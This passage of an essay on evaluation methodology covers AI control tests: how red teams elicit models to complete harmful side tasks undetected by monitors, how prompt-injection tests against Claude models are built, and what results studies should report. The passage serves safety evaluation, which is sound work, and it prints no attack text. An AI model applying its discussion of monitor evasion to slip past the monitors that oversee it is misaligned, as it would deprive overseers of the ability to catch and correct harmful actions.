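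In the same card, Anthropic treated low scores on LinuxBench as evidence that Mythos 5 was not meaningfully better at evading monitors than earlier models. But it reported no similar search for instructions on that test, so those scores may also have been too low. In September it did run such a search on LinuxArena, and the success rates of almost all the models rose markedly.

Anthropic seems to have had a related problem with Opus 4.6. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's review of the February card, reports that the model was "under-elicited" on Subversion Strategy, badly enough to undermine Anthropic's confidence in the results. That test measures whether a model can take harmful one-time actions at a strategically chosen frequency. The caveat does not apply to the 18% on SHADE-Arena.

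Anthropic takes its September results, together with a test of how well the model controls its written reasoning, as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". That caution seems about right, because the tests measure what a model can do when told to attack, on a limited set of tasks and against one monitor. A low score would be even weaker evidence that a model is easy to monitor, because a better search might raise the score.

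### Comparing protocols

To find out which of two protocols is safer, evaluators need to use the same tasks and set both protocols to the same level of usefulness. They also need an attack fitted to each one. Suppose the invoice company's red team spends three weeks developing an attack on the current protocol and achieves an uncaught success rate of 28%. The company then installs a new monitor, and the same attack succeeds only 8% of the time. After another three weeks of work on the new protocol, the red team gets the rate up to 22%:

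| | Current protocol | New protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Attack developed for the current protocol | 28% | 8% |
| Attack developed for each protocol | 28% | 22% |

If both protocols are equally useful, the new one is about 6 points safer against an attacker who has had time to adapt. The other 14 points of apparent improvement came from reusing an attack designed for the old protocol. The company might still care about the 8% result if it expects attackers to know only the old protocol, but it would need a reason to expect that.

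Anthropic's prompt injection tests, in which a Claude model is the target, have the same weakness. For its browser test, Anthropic developed attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models. Low success rates may partly reflect the old attacks being poorly suited to the newer models.

A stronger attack can also erase one model's advantage over another. In a test on coding tasks, one of Gray Swan's automated attackers succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 and 9.70% against Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. A stronger version of the attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and 86.87% against Fable 5. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker unrealistically powerful but useful as a stress test. The ranking reversed, but the gap of about 4 points is small, so the safest conclusion is that Opus 5's earlier advantage disappeared.

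### Comparing models as attackers

To compare how dangerous different models are as attackers, an evaluator has to keep the monitor fixed. Each model should also get the same elicitation effort, which is hard to arrange. If models A and B are equally capable, instructions developed on A might still give A a success rate of 20% and B only 12%, while instructions developed on B do the reverse. An evaluator who developed instructions only on A would wrongly conclude that A was more dangerous.

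In September, Anthropic partly solved this problem by trying every set of instructions it had found on every model and reporting each model's best result. In June, it had searched for better instructions only for Mythos 5, and compared the result with Mythos Preview's score under standard instructions. The June comparison was still informative, because Mythos 5 didn't clearly do better even with this advantage.

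Anthropic doesn't say which models it used in the September search. On LinuxArena, the search helped Mythos 5.1 the most and Opus 4.8 the least. Mythos 5.1 may have had more untapped ability, or the instructions may have suited it better. Running a separate search on each model with the same budget would help distinguish these explanations. Reporting how the success rate rose during each search would also be useful, because a rate still climbing at the end probably understates what the model can do.

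Choosing each model's best result adds the same upward bias as choosing the best of many policies. If every model gets the same number of tries, the bias partly cancels out in comparisons between models, but it is larger for models whose results are noisier.

Refusals can also make a capable attacker look weak. Suppose a model refuses the side task in 60 of 100 runs and succeeds without being caught in 10 of the other 40. Its uncaught success rate is 10% across all runs but 25% across the runs it attempts. Another model that never refuses and succeeds uncaught in 15 of 100 runs would look more dangerous, although it does worse per attempt. Counting refusals as failures makes sense if the model would also refuse in real use. It might not if it was only refusing an instruction to do harm, since a misaligned model would be pursuing its own goal rather than following an instruction.

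Finally, evaluators have to check which model they tested. In Gray Swan's first coding test, Anthropic's safety filters diverted many requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which answered 99% of the valid requests sent to Fable 5 and 57% of those sent to Opus 5. The scores are fine for comparing the products that customers use, but the Fable 5 score provides almost no information about the underlying model.

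### Comparing studies

Two studies by different teams usually differ in several ways at once. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5 and found it more capable than Mythos Preview of completing harmful side tasks undetected. Anthropic, which included AISI's conclusions in the June card, found Mythos 5 less capable than Mythos Preview on both SHADE-Arena and LinuxBench.

Anthropic thinks the disagreement is most likely due to differences in the tasks and monitoring. That's plausible, but there are other possible explanations. AISI reported side-task success and the area under the ROC curve, whereas Anthropic reported the share of runs that succeeded below a threshold. AISI also acknowledged that it had done only limited elicitation of both the models and the monitors. The published figures don't show how much each difference contributed.

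Shared references would help. Suppose two labs each test their own attack against their own monitor, and both also run a published reference attack against a published reference monitor:

| Uncaught success rate | Lab 1 | Lab 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own attack, own monitor | 20% | 35% |
| Reference attack, reference monitor | 10% | 25% |

Lab 2's rate is 15 points higher in both rows. If both labs ran the reference pair in the same way, Lab 2's tasks are probably easier to attack, which could explain the whole difference in the first row. If the reference pair had scored 10% at both labs, that difference would more likely be due to the labs' own attacks or monitors. To separate the effect of the attack from that of the monitor, each lab could also run its own attack against the reference monitor and the reference attack against its own monitor, as in the crossed designs described earlier. Subtracting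 one row from the other is only a rough guide, because a change of tasks may affect one attack more than another.

References go out of date as models improve. Anthropic had good reason to upgrade its monitor, since the test is supposed to resemble its current monitoring. A developer that upgrades can keep its results comparable with earlier ones by using both the old and new monitors for one card. This adds little work when the monitor scores runs only after they finish, because the old monitor can score the new transcripts. However, the attack would have been chosen to evade the new monitor, so the old monitor might look better than it is.

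Run-level data can remove some of the differences between studies that lack shared references. A reader with a record of every run can apply another study's definition of success, move the threshold or recalculate the intervals. The reader can also change how runs are weighted in the average. If an attack succeeds undetected in 20 of 40 runs on one task and none of 10 on another, the rate is 40% over all runs but 25% when averaged by task.

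Developers can publish these records without publishing the transcripts, which might help real attackers. A list of task labels, outcomes and suspicion scores is enough for most recalculations. But no recalculation can show how a model would have performed with better instructions or on tasks that nobody ran.

### What a study should report

This is a minimum list of what evaluators should report so that others can compare their results:

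| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The tasks, their number and the benchmark version | Mistaking easier tasks for a stronger attack |
| The monitor's model, version and instructions, and what it sees | Mistaking a weaker monitor for a more capable attacker |
| The threshold and the false positive rate on honest runs | Assuming that two monitors are equally strict because they use the same threshold |
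| Usefulness on honest runs | Calling a protocol safer when it only blocks more work |
| Counts of attempts, completed side tasks, completed main tasks and flags, including their overlaps | Comparing rates that define success differently |
| Refusals, and errors with the rule for excluding them | Mistaking a refusal or a crash for an inability to attack |
| The agent's reasoning budget, and which model answered each request | Attributing the effect of a setting or a substitute model to the tested model |
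| The number of attacks tried, the search budget, and the models and protocols used to develop them | Mistaking greater effort for greater capability |
| Whether the final result comes from new tasks | Mistaking a lucky result for a strong attack |
| Runs per task, and whether intervals treat tasks or runs as the sample | Treating repeats of a few tasks as independent evidence |
| Results for a reference attack and monitor, or a record of every run | Attributing a difference between studies to the wrong cause |
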